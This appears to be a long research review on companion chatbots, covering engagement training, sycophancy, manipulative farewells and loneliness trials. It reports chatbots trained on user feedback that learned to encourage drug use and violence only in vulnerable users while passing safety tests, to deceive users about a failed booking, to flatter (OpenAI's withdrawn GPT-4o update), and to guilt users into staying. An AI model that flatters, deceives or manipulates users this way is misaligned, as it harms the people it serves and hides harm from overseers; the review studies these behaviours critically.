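The auction of Character.AI produced a much lower price. On December 2, 2026, the company named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder for the app, with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration (Character.AI Team, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Of that, $24.7 million is cash, according to *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business* (2026), a report in The News International. Disney is to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The $32 million bid is about half a year's revenue at August's rate, but buyers at a bankruptcy auction expect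 a bargain, and the lawsuits probably lowered the price too.

The sale is not yet final. The court has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8, and the company expects to complete the deal around December 31. Forty-two state attorneys general had opposed a sale that would include chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). The company has since said that the buyer, backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors, will not receive any accounts of users under 18 (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

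If the court approves the sale, the buyer will pay less than $3 per monthly user for an app whose computing costs exceed its revenue. The buyer could close that gap by limiting free conversations, or by making them longer and filling them with adverts.

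## Does training or selecting a chatbot for engagement change how it treats users?

Chai showed in 2023 that it is fairly easy to find chatbot replies that make conversations longer. It is harder to find out how training for engagement changes the way chatbots treat people. Chai trained its chatbots on engagement but didn't report how they treated people, and most researchers who have studied this trained chatbots on something else, usually approval ratings.

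### How Chai trained on engagement

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes the method that Chai's researchers tested on its own app. They started with GPT-J, a freely available language model that is small by today's standards, and used a version further trained on novels. Training on ordinary dialogue had led to bland replies.

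Next they built a reward model, a second, smaller model that scores draft replies. Developers often pay people to rank replies to train such a model, but Chai used its users' ordinary behavior. In the simplest version, a reply counted as good if the user wrote back and bad if not. Another version counted a reply as bad if the user pressed the button for a different one.

On the live app, the chatbot drafted four replies to each message, and the user saw only the one the reward model scored highest. The chatbot stayed the same, so any change came from selection alone.

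Users sent up to 70% more messages per conversation. Each tenfold increase in the reward model's training examples added about 11 percentage points. Choosing from sixteen drafts instead of four added roughly another 14%, but took four times as much computation.

Irvine and colleagues also followed new users for thirty days, comparing three reward models with no reward model at all.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
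|---|---|---|
| The user carries on | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 10% of users would normally still be active on day 30, the best version would keep 13%.

The version with the largest increase in conversation length had the smallest increase in retention. A subscription company can therefore keep more customers without making their conversations much longer, as the earlier formula allowed. People may return because they seldom have to discard the chatbot's replies, though they might also have grown attached to it.

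Irvine and colleagues assume that people who talk for longer and come back are enjoying themselves. They didn't measure wellbeing or describe how the replies the reward model selected differed from those it rejected. The model may have given higher scores to jokes, flirting or questions. They released the anonymised conversations, so other researchers could look for such patterns. The paper establishes that at least one companion company deliberately optimized for engagement, which Muldoon and Parke could only infer.

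### Chatbots that learned whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, examined a chatbot's replies, though only in simulation. They took a small Meta model that already had safety training and had other language models play its users and rate each conversation thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on this feedback, collected new conversations, and repeated the process.

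In one setting, simulated users confided in the chatbot as they would in a therapist, for instance about a temptation to take drugs. They gave better feedback when the chatbot encouraged them. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging drug use, theft and violence.

Real users would rarely all reward harmful encouragement, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share who did to 2%. Background notes on these users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to encourage harm in these users while giving everyone else sensible advice. The result held even when the notes didn't describe them as gullible.

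A company would struggle to notice harm to 2% of its users. In a test group of 50,000, that is 1,000 people, too few to move most averages. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this chatbot and the original. Williams and colleagues mixed in safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data. This improved the test scores but barely reduced the harm. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In one, however, the chatbot had been lying to users about a failed booking, and after filtering it learned to talk them out of booking.

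Williams and colleagues also had the chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at a reply, but the finding is another reason not to define induced demand by what the provider believes.

The simulation can't show how many real people reward harmful replies, because the researchers set that number in advance. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, suggests that some do. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received a thumbs-up more often than average. But each rating covered a whole conversation, so users may have liked some other part of it.

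### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, because it was too sycophantic, or too inclined to tell people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing it on Friday, April 25, saw the problem by Sunday, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

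The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats sometimes made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI had changed several things at once and published no separate test of each, so its explanation is an informed diagnosis rather than an experimental result.

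Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, whose ratings and usage suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's launch process included no test for sycophancy, and the company launched the version based on the users' data despite the testers' doubts. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

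OpenAI caught the problem within two days of releasing the new version to all users. If that version had flattered only the most susceptible 2%, as in the simulation, the company might have kept it.

### Models before and after tuning

Preference tuning is further training that makes a model more likely to give replies of the kind people rate highly. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a clean comparison of a model before and after this training. In the study, 530 people from 52 countries talked to several versions of a Meta model without knowing which was which. One of the four topics was their own emotional wellbeing. Two of the versions were tuned on ratings that 1,500 people, including these participants, had given to chatbot replies two years earlier.

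An AI grader then scored the replies on scales from 1 to 10. The extra training raised sycophancy by 0.50 points and relationship-seeking behaviour, such as claiming shared experiences or acting as a friend, by 0.63 points. It also made replies more specific to the person's situation, by 0.46 points.

Participants gave higher ratings for all three traits. Each additional point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher on a 100-point scale, compared with 2.3 points for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. Multiplying these figures by the change in each trait gives about 2.2 points for specificity and 1.8 for the other two combined. By this rough calculation, tuning for approval made the model more useful and more ingratiating by similar amounts.

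Tuning the model on user ratings didn't reliably make people talk more. Participants sent more messages to the version tuned to their own ratings than to the original, but not to the version tuned on everyone's pooled ratings, even though people preferred it. Approval is therefore an imperfect proxy for engagement, even within a single conversation. Meta had already preference-tuned the original model, so the experiment measures the effect of additional tuning.

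Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically how training can amplify a bias in people's ratings. Roughly, a model will come to agree with users more if, among the replies it would already give, the agreeable ones earn a higher reward on average. Chai's method, in which a reward model selects one of four drafts, illustrates the effect. Suppose one draft in five flatters the user, and the reward model always prefers a flattering draft. The chance that at least one of the four flatters is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, so selection nearly triples the amount of flattery, even though nobody asked for it. A weaker preference would have a smaller effect.

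The strength of the preference for agreeable replies depends on whom a company asks. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human judgements. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, people chose the more agreeable reply 28% of the time and the less agreeable one 20% of the time. In the other cases, the two replies were equally agreeable. Much of this preference was harmless because the user was right.

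The gap widened to 23 percentage points when Chatbot Arena users made mistaken claims about morality or other people. In a second dataset, annotators recruited in five countries to represent diverse values slightly preferred the less agreeable reply to such claims. A companion company that learns from its own users would probably see preferences closer to those in Chatbot Arena, because its users are talking about their own quarrels and breakups.

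Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found two ways a chatbot can become more sycophantic without human ratings. Training a small model to score well with an AI judge that emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness raised inappropriate agreement by 3 percentage points, compared with using a judge that de-emphasized them. Placing a profile of the user just before their message raised it by an average of 7 points across 14 models, without any training. A companion's memory feature alone could therefore make it more agreeable.

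Preference tuning may not be the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models at each stage of training. Most of the sycophancy was already present before preference tuning, after the models had learned from examples of good replies. Preference tuning raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of about 4 percentage points in those four. But the models were small, and many of the example replies came from larger, preference-tuned models, so raters' tastes could have influenced the smaller models through those replies.

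Average scores can also miss changes that matter to particular users. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) followed 30 open models through 741 saved versions. Average sycophancy could rise or fall at different stages of training, but the later stages, including preference tuning, mostly determined which questions a model gave in to the user on.

These studies make it likely that a companion would flatter people to some extent even if its maker had no interest in engagement. They don't show how much more it would flatter them if it were trained for engagement, because none of them involved training a model that way.

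### What companions say when users leave

People often say goodbye to a chatbot, which signals to the company's software that they are about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations across three datasets, and in more than half of the longest conversations.

They then audited six popular companion apps. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and announced that it was leaving. The researchers did this 200 times per app, and two of them judged whether each of the 1,200 replies was emotionally manipulative.

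| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell | Carried adverts at the time |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57.0% | Yes |
| Replika | 31.0% | No |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. With Flourish, a wellness app, it falls to 31%.

De Freitas and colleagues sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics and tested five of them in preregistered experiments, publishing their plans in advance. The abstract refers to four such experiments, but the paper describes three, so the fourth is presumably the audit.

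In the first experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The companion replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of the five tactics, chosen at random. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes, and they did not know of any extra pay for staying. In the last experiment, another 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to quit such an app. The table combines these results with the audit.

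| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Intent to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claims to need the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
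| Describes holding the user back | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Ignores the farewell | 3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies used two tactics.

The most effective reply was the hook "before you go, I want to say one more thing". The paper reports that it drew up to 14 times more messages, but that multiple is so large because hardly anyone writes anything after a neutral goodbye. Measured in time, the effect was about 80 seconds. Someone who heard the same line every night might learn to ignore it.

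Curiosity explained much of the hook's effect, while anger led participants to write more in response to all five tactics, often to tell the companion off. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving. 43% of participants answered politely, and some comforted the companion.

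In the second experiment, with 1,160 people, the hook worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale but did not change how much people expected to enjoy talking further, which makes it a small, brief case of wanting something more without liking it more.

Clingy and coercive replies made people much more likely to say they would quit the app and warn others about it. The hook did not measurably increase either response, even though people recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that tracked both engagement and complaints would probably drop the clingy and coercive replies and keep the hook.

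The participants were paid and had just met the companion. Guilt had no measurable effect on whether they stayed, but it might affect someone who has confided in the same companion for a year.

### Four explanations for the farewells

In their audit, De Freitas and colleagues show what the apps do but leave open whether the behaviour comes from optimization, developers' instructions or other training.

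Two details suggest that engagement training isn't the whole explanation. First, Chai, whose researchers published their method for optimizing engagement, used manipulative farewells least often among the five apps that used them. Second, if tests on live users had shaped the farewells, the hook should have been the most common tactic, because it kept people chatting longest and annoyed them least. Instead, the two most common tactics were the two that kept people chatting for the shortest time. Neither detail is decisive, because Chai may have changed its methods since 2023, and training on whole conversations could affect farewells by accident.

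Fiction in the training data is a plausible alternative explanation. Characters in novels seldom let someone leave without drama, and the reply in which the companion grabs the user's arm reads like role-play. Yang and colleagues found that training examples involving personas tended to score higher for sycophancy than others. But Chai's researchers preferred novels to ordinary dialogue because the replies were more captivating. A company can optimize for engagement through its choice of training data, so the two explanations partly overlap.

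Users may also be getting the characters they want. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the auditors picked at random from the popular characters on the screen. Someone who chooses a possessive vampire can expect it to object when they leave. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) found no dominant style of response on Character.AI, probably because its users create so many different characters. Users' choice of character can't explain the result for Replika, which offers a single companion and still had a rate of 31%. And if an app promotes the characters that people talk to most, it is selecting for engagement even if it doesn't train a model to increase it.

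Finally, developers may have written the behaviour into the companion's instructions. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) found many manipulative design features and game-like rewards in the interfaces of five companion apps. Companies design interfaces deliberately, so some are evidently willing to use such methods. That doesn't prove anyone told a companion to beg, since an instruction to be affectionate and keep the conversation going might be enough to cause it.

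*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) takes the absence of manipulation in Flourish as a sign that manipulation is a design choice. Flourish does prove that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them. But it was the only one of the six apps that sold no premium extras, and it is a public benefit corporation with a focus on mental health. Any of these differences, or its model and instructions, could explain the result.

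To isolate the effect of engagement training, a company would need to compare the same model, characters and instructions with and without the reward model. Chai made nearly that comparison in 2023, but its researchers reported how many messages users sent, not what the companion said when users tried to leave.

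## Do companion AIs relieve loneliness, and for how long?

A chatbot that flatters people and tries to keep them from leaving could still make them less lonely. Experiments show that talking to a companion relieves loneliness for at least a few minutes. The relief doesn't seem to build up over a week, and in a two-week trial a supportive chatbot did no better than keeping a one-sentence diary. In surveys lasting a year, people who use chatbots more for company tend to be slightly worse off, but nobody has shown that the chatbots cause this.

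### Fifteen minutes of company

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiments. In one, online workers rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after spending fifteen minutes on a randomly assigned activity.

| Activity | People | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
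| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Chatting with an AI they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

With the companion, average loneliness fell by a quarter of the usual spread between people (an effect size of 0.25). Psychologists would call that small, but it was about the same as the effect of talking to a stranger (0.24). The companion ran on a version of GPT-3, so a current model might do better.

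The companion's advantage over YouTube could be due to chance, because the reported figures imply that the gap of 3.7 points has a margin of error of nearly 5 points. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the companion worked better because loneliness fell reliably in the companion group and not quite reliably in the YouTube group, but that doesn't establish a reliable difference between the two. The advantage over doing nothing is much clearer, although part of it arises because sitting alone for fifteen minutes made people lonelier.

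A larger experiment, with 1,381 people, tested whether the companion's manner matters. Fifteen minutes with a caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points. The same model, instructed to be formal and unemotional, reduced it by 2.1 points, and a chatbot that could only do sums, convert units and correct grammar made no difference. People rated how "heard" they felt at 71 out of 100 with the companion and 25 with the formal assistant.

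The warmth that might keep people talking also seems to provide much of the relief, which complicates the case against relationship-seeking behaviour. A company that removed all the warmth would probably remove some of the relief too. However, the formal assistant in the experiment was colder than ChatGPT usually is, so the experiment doesn't show that dedicated companions relieve loneliness better than the general assistants most people use.

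### A week of daily chats

De Freitas and colleagues next asked people to chat with a companion for fifteen minutes a day for a week, while a control group only rated their loneliness each day. The companion used GPT-4 and remembered earlier conversations. Among the 314 people who completed all seven days, loneliness averaged 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after it, an effect size of 0.20. Chatting still relieved loneliness on the seventh day, so the relief wasn't just due to novelty.

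But each day's relief had apparently worn off by the next day. The control group scored 37.1 on the second day and 33.1 on the fifth, so before their daily chat, people with a companion were about as lonely as people without one.

Loneliness also declined over the week in both groups, by about 0.9 points a day with the companion and 1.4 without it. At that rate, the control group's loneliness fell by about 8.5 points from the first day to the last, a larger drop than a chat produced. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people may have found the daily questions caring. Without a control group, researchers would have credited the chatbot with the companion group's whole decline.

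More people dropped out of the companion group (23%) than the control group (14%), perhaps because they disliked the chats, but the results were similar when De Freitas and colleagues included the dropouts. People who sent more messages felt slightly more relief, about one point for every dozen messages. Longer chats may help more, or people may write more when a chat is already helping.

In the published version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), De Freitas and colleagues describe the effect as "momentary reductions" in loneliness. De Freitas's review of the field, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), likewise calls it "acute rather than durable relief".

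### Two weeks with a chatbot or a stranger

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia tested whether these small daily improvements add up. They recruited 296 students in their first semester, when many people have few friends (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). They randomly assigned each student to spend two weeks texting a supportive chatbot called Sam, texting another new student, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. The students completed a standard loneliness questionnaire at the start and on day 15.

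Only the students who texted each other became less lonely, by around nine percent, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with Sam, the chatbot, reduced loneliness no more than writing in a journal. But students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling, so the chatbot helped in the moment, as in the earlier experiments.

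*Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so a lack of sympathy doesn't explain Sam's failure. Both texting groups exchanged eight to ten messages a day, but the students expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. Li suspects that people feel less lonely when they can give support as well as receive it. A simpler explanation is that students can go on to meet each other in person, and a third of the human pairs exchanged contact details at the end.

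De Freitas points out that the human pairs had met briefly in person first, and that Sam may not have remembered earlier conversations. The meeting could explain some of the human partners' advantage. It can't explain why Sam did no better than a journal, but a poor memory might. With only about a hundred students in each group, the trial could have missed a small benefit. Most of the students weren't very lonely at the start, so the result may not apply to very lonely people.

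Longer trials have mostly found no effect in either direction. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a companion made no detectable difference to psychosocial health. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found no overall effect on social health compared with playing word games. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found no significant differences between the types of chatbot and conversation assigned to participants. These trials are evidence against both large average harms and large average benefits within a month.

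### Two ways to misread a survey

Most of the evidence on effects beyond a few weeks comes from people who chose for themselves whether to use a companion. This creates two problems that bias the results in opposite directions.

The first is selection, which also made the Gallup survey of young people hard to interpret. If lonely people are more likely to seek out companion AIs, users will be lonelier on average than non-users even if the AIs have no effect on loneliness.

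The second is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. Suppose a woman's loneliness score varies around an average of 40, and she downloads a companion in a bad month when it has reached 60. A month later her score will probably be closer to 40 whatever she does, and she may well credit the companion with the improvement.

Comparing users with non-users tends to make companion AIs look harmful, while following new users over time tends to make the AIs look helpful. Random assignment deals with both problems because the two groups start out equally lonely and would drift back towards their usual levels of loneliness at the same rate.

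### Which comes first, loneliness or the chatbot?

Folk and Dunn (2026, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*) surveyed the same people every four months for a year to try to learn whether using AI for companionship affects loneliness or lonelier people are more likely to turn to it. Hedrih (2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*) reports that 2,149 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia took part, and 979 completed all four surveys. At any given time, 26% to 30% were using chatbots socially, which included asking for advice on life decisions.

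Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and that people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months after that. When they used a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use didn't predict feeling more disconnected.

The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is therefore stronger than the evidence for the reverse. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains the mismatch by saying that social connection is a stable part of how people see themselves, so a chatbot is unlikely to change it much in a few months. That is plausible, but Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with a single question, a noisier measure, and testing two measures gave them two chances to find a link.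 They call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

They also accounted for events such as breakups and moving house, which might make someone lonelier and more interested in chatbots at the same time. Slower changes are harder to rule out. Someone whose friends are gradually drifting away might turn to a chatbot in March and only feel the full isolation in July.

### Self-disclosure and small social networks

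Some users seem to do much worse than others. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Just under 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but about half described their chatbots with words like "friend" or "romantic partner". Of the chats that 244 of them donated, more than 80% involved seeking emotional or social support. Asking only for people's main reason will therefore miss a lot of companionship use.

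Heavier users had higher well-being overall. But among people with few friends or relatives to confide in, heavier use was linked to lower well-being, especially if they had started using the chatbot for companionship. Greater willingness to share sensitive personal information with the chatbot was also linked to lower well-being. The overall positive link may be partly an artefact, because the score for heavy use included a question about being proud to use chatbots, and people who are proud of what they do may be happier in general.

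The result for self-disclosure is surprising at first, since confiding in other people usually goes with higher well-being. The researchers suggest this is because a chatbot can't confide in return and may respond badly to serious problems. But the sensitive topics included drug use and suicidal thoughts, and people with those problems probably had low well-being before they opened the app. People with good friends may also confide in them instead of a chatbot. Diyi Yang, whose lab ran the study, says that in many cases people "actually feel more lonely engaging with AI", but a survey at a single point in time can't establish that using AI made them lonelier.

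### What happened to Character.AI users after a year

The same group surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI for *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots. In both surveys, participants rated six statements about their life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, support and sense of belonging.

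Zhang and colleagues found an indirect link, but no direct one, between how heavily people used the app at the start and their well-being a year later. Heavy users tended to remain heavy users. People who used chatbots heavily at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

Each link in this chain is weak, and the combined effect is very small. Use one standard deviation above average, which is a large difference, predicts well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower through this chain, or roughly 0.03 points on the seven-point scale.

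Zhang and colleagues' estimates don't support their claim that less in-person contact mainly explains the link between chatbot use and lower well-being. For intensity of use, the part of the link that runs through in-person contact was −0.02 and the rest was −0.06, so in-person contact accounts for less than a third of the estimated total. The −0.06 estimate narrowly missed statistical significance, but that doesn't mean the effect is zero.

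Zhang and colleagues also can't tell whether chatbots displaced human contact, because they asked about in-person contact only in the second survey. Their figures for chatbot use and well-being at that time come from the same survey, so unhappy people might have withdrawn from their friends first and then talked to chatbots more. When the researchers gave more weight to people's earlier chatbot use, the link between use and well-being weakened but stayed negative.

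Dropout adds to the uncertainty. Nearly 63% of the original participants didn't return, mostly because they had left the website that recruited them. Those who returned had already been less happy and lighter users in the first survey. Average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey to 4.41 in the second, but some of that fall is due to this difference in who returned. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for dropout statistically, which helps only with differences they could measure or model.

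### How relief and decline can both be true

The short experiments and the year-long surveys measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. An experiment that compares loneliness before and after a chat shows how much the chat helps, but not whether the person's usual level of loneliness is rising.

Suppose a man scores 37 for loneliness each evening, and a chat with his companion AI lowers this to 31. Suppose also that the chats lead him to turn down a few invitations, and that the loss of company raises his starting score by 0.1 points a day. After sixty days, he starts the evening at 43 and a chat lowers this to 37, his original starting score. Each chat still lowers his score by six points, so he would be right to say that it makes him feel better. A week-long trial would probably miss the increase in his starting score, because it would be only 0.7 points.

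The numbers are invented, and the decline depends on what the chats replace. If he would otherwise have watched television alone, he loses no company and his usual score need not rise. It could fall if talking to the companion gave him the confidence to accept more invitations.

*Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes some evidence of such a split, from marketing research in which companions improved users' mental health but could damage their relationships with other people. To measure the decline directly, researchers would have to assign people to months with or without a companion and record how lonely they were on ordinary days, not just after a chat.

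### Who seems to gain

Some findings suggest lasting benefits. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which college students who received a companion designed for wellness became less lonely and felt more connected to their university than students who didn't. PsyPost reports on a study in which Replika users and a comparison group started at similar levels of loneliness, but the Replika users were less lonely after one, three and five months.

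Neither result is conclusive. Students in the six-week study's control group received nothing, so some of the benefit may have come from taking part in a programme and expecting it to help. In the Replika study, teachers were also supposed to pay more attention to participants' psychological needs, which makes it harder to isolate the chatbot's effect. Still, the wellness companion may have succeeded where Sam failed because its makers designed it to improve users' lives, not just to be a friend.

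Deep attachment isn't a reliable sign of loneliness either. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) sorted 467 British and American adults who used AI socially into five groups by how they related to it. The most attached group was the least lonely, scoring 2.6 on a seven-point scale against an average of 3.5. The group that treated AI most like a tool was the loneliest, at 4.1. Hours spent with companions had no clear link with loneliness.

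The most attached group contained only about 30 people, though, and group membership explained just 4% of the variation in loneliness. It explained 34% of the variation in how far people's need for closeness was met, but the questions asked how talking to the AI had affected that need, so a strong link was almost guaranteed. The survey also covered only current users, who had used their companions for 19 months on average, so it probably missed people who quit because they were disappointed.

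On average, even the most attached users were unsure whether their companion could feel anything, so they could evidently value it without mistaking it for a person.

People who use AI to prepare for human contact may also benefit. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment in which people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, while the other half talked to the AI about something irrelevant. Those who had prepared were more likely to go on to have the conversation.

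Averages can also hide a large benefit to a few people. In a survey that De Freitas cites, 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. They could be wrong about what saved them, but even if they were right, the benefit would barely change an average loneliness score.

It is hardest to judge whether companions help people with almost nobody to talk to. These people have the most to gain, since a companion is less likely to replace a friend, and Dunn suggests that companions could be valuable to isolated older people. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, she compares companions to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else. Yet in the Stanford survey, heavy users with few people to confide in had low well-being. The companion may have harmed them, or they may simply have been the people who needed it most. Dunn says that nobody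 yet knows whether chatbots help severely lonely people, and the main experiments on relief recruited students and online workers, most of whom were not severely lonely.

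## Does using a companion AI make people want more of it?

In the largest trial so far, people who talked to a warm chatbot for a month ended up wanting AI companionship more than people who talked to a cold one. By the end of the month, the warm chatbot had lost some of its appeal, and its users were no better off. This is the best evidence that using a companion can make people want more of it, but it relies mostly on what people said they wanted. In a smaller trial that tracked what people did after they stopped being paid, most stopped using their companion.

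### One model, five levels of warmth

Kirk and colleagues wanted to vary how strongly a chatbot encourages a bond with the user while keeping everything else about it the same. They define relationship-seeking behaviour to include humour, displays of emotion, claims to have lived through things, and signs of personal interest in the user. They did not use written instructions to make the chatbot behave this way because a user can undo them by asking it to talk differently.

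Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector instead. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers as it produces a reply, and a steering vector is another list that researchers add partway through the calculation. The team trained its vector on nearly 16,000 pairs of replies, one relationship-seeking and one more distant, so that adding it to a Meta model made relationship-seeking replies more likely.

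Multiplying the vector by a number, λ, sets its strength. At λ = 0 the model behaves normally. At +1 it is warm and sociable, and at −1, where the vector is subtracted, it is formal and detached. In tests, simulated users asked the chatbot halfway through a conversation to be friendlier or more like a tool. The steered model barely changed, while models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale.

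The main trial recruited 2,028 UK adults, by the paper's latest count. It randomly assigned each person to one of five settings (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), to discuss either their own emotional life or UK policy, and to a chatbot that either did or didn't remember earlier conversations. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people from the same pool had a single session and, about a month later, answered more questions.

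Of the people who started the daily conversations, 91% reached the last one, and no group lost more people than the others. This makes the comparisons between settings more trustworthy.

### Liking slipped while wanting grew

The table compares people who had one of the two warm versions with people who had one of the two cold ones. All the measures run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm minus cold, averaged over the trial | Change over the month |
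|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (could be chance) | Steady |
| Mood just after a conversation | +2.5 | The lift faded with the warm versions |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with the warm versions |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with the warm versions |
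| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared at the end, allowing for answers at the start |

The warm chatbot's lead fell from 11 points to 4 because people got slightly bored with it and slightly used to the cold one. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19. Over twenty sessions, the warm chatbot lost about three points out of a hundred, but it was still more engaging than the cold one at the end.

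Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly by how sad participants felt at the end of each week's conversations. This sadness rose by an average of 1.9 points a week. Participants also felt less understood as the weeks went by.

Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, though, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. They were rating the statement that they felt sad their conversations "are finished this week", and they could have been sad about the permanent ending without having become more dependent on the chatbot. Everyone faced the same ending, so the faster rise with the warm versions is still some evidence of growing dependence, but that difference was only just statistically significant.

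Participants' answers about the future are better evidence. Before and after the trial, they rated how likely they were to seek companionship from an AI, on a scale from "I will never do this" to "I will certainly do this." A warm chatbot raised the final rating by 5.8 points compared with a cold one, and talking about emotional matters raised it by 7.5 points compared with talking about policy. Among people who had only one session, neither difference was detectable a month later, so the effect seems to require repeated use. This comes close to meeting Becker and Murphy's test for potential addiction, in which consuming something now increases how much a person consumes later. It falls short because the ratings measure intention rather than consumption, and someone whose rating rises from 30 to 36 may never download a companion app.

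Kirk and colleagues also wanted a measure that didn't rely on self-report. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the chatbot and finishing at once. Pay was fixed, so participants weren't paid for the extra time a goodbye took. 44% still chose to say goodbye, and they were much sadder about the ending than those who left.

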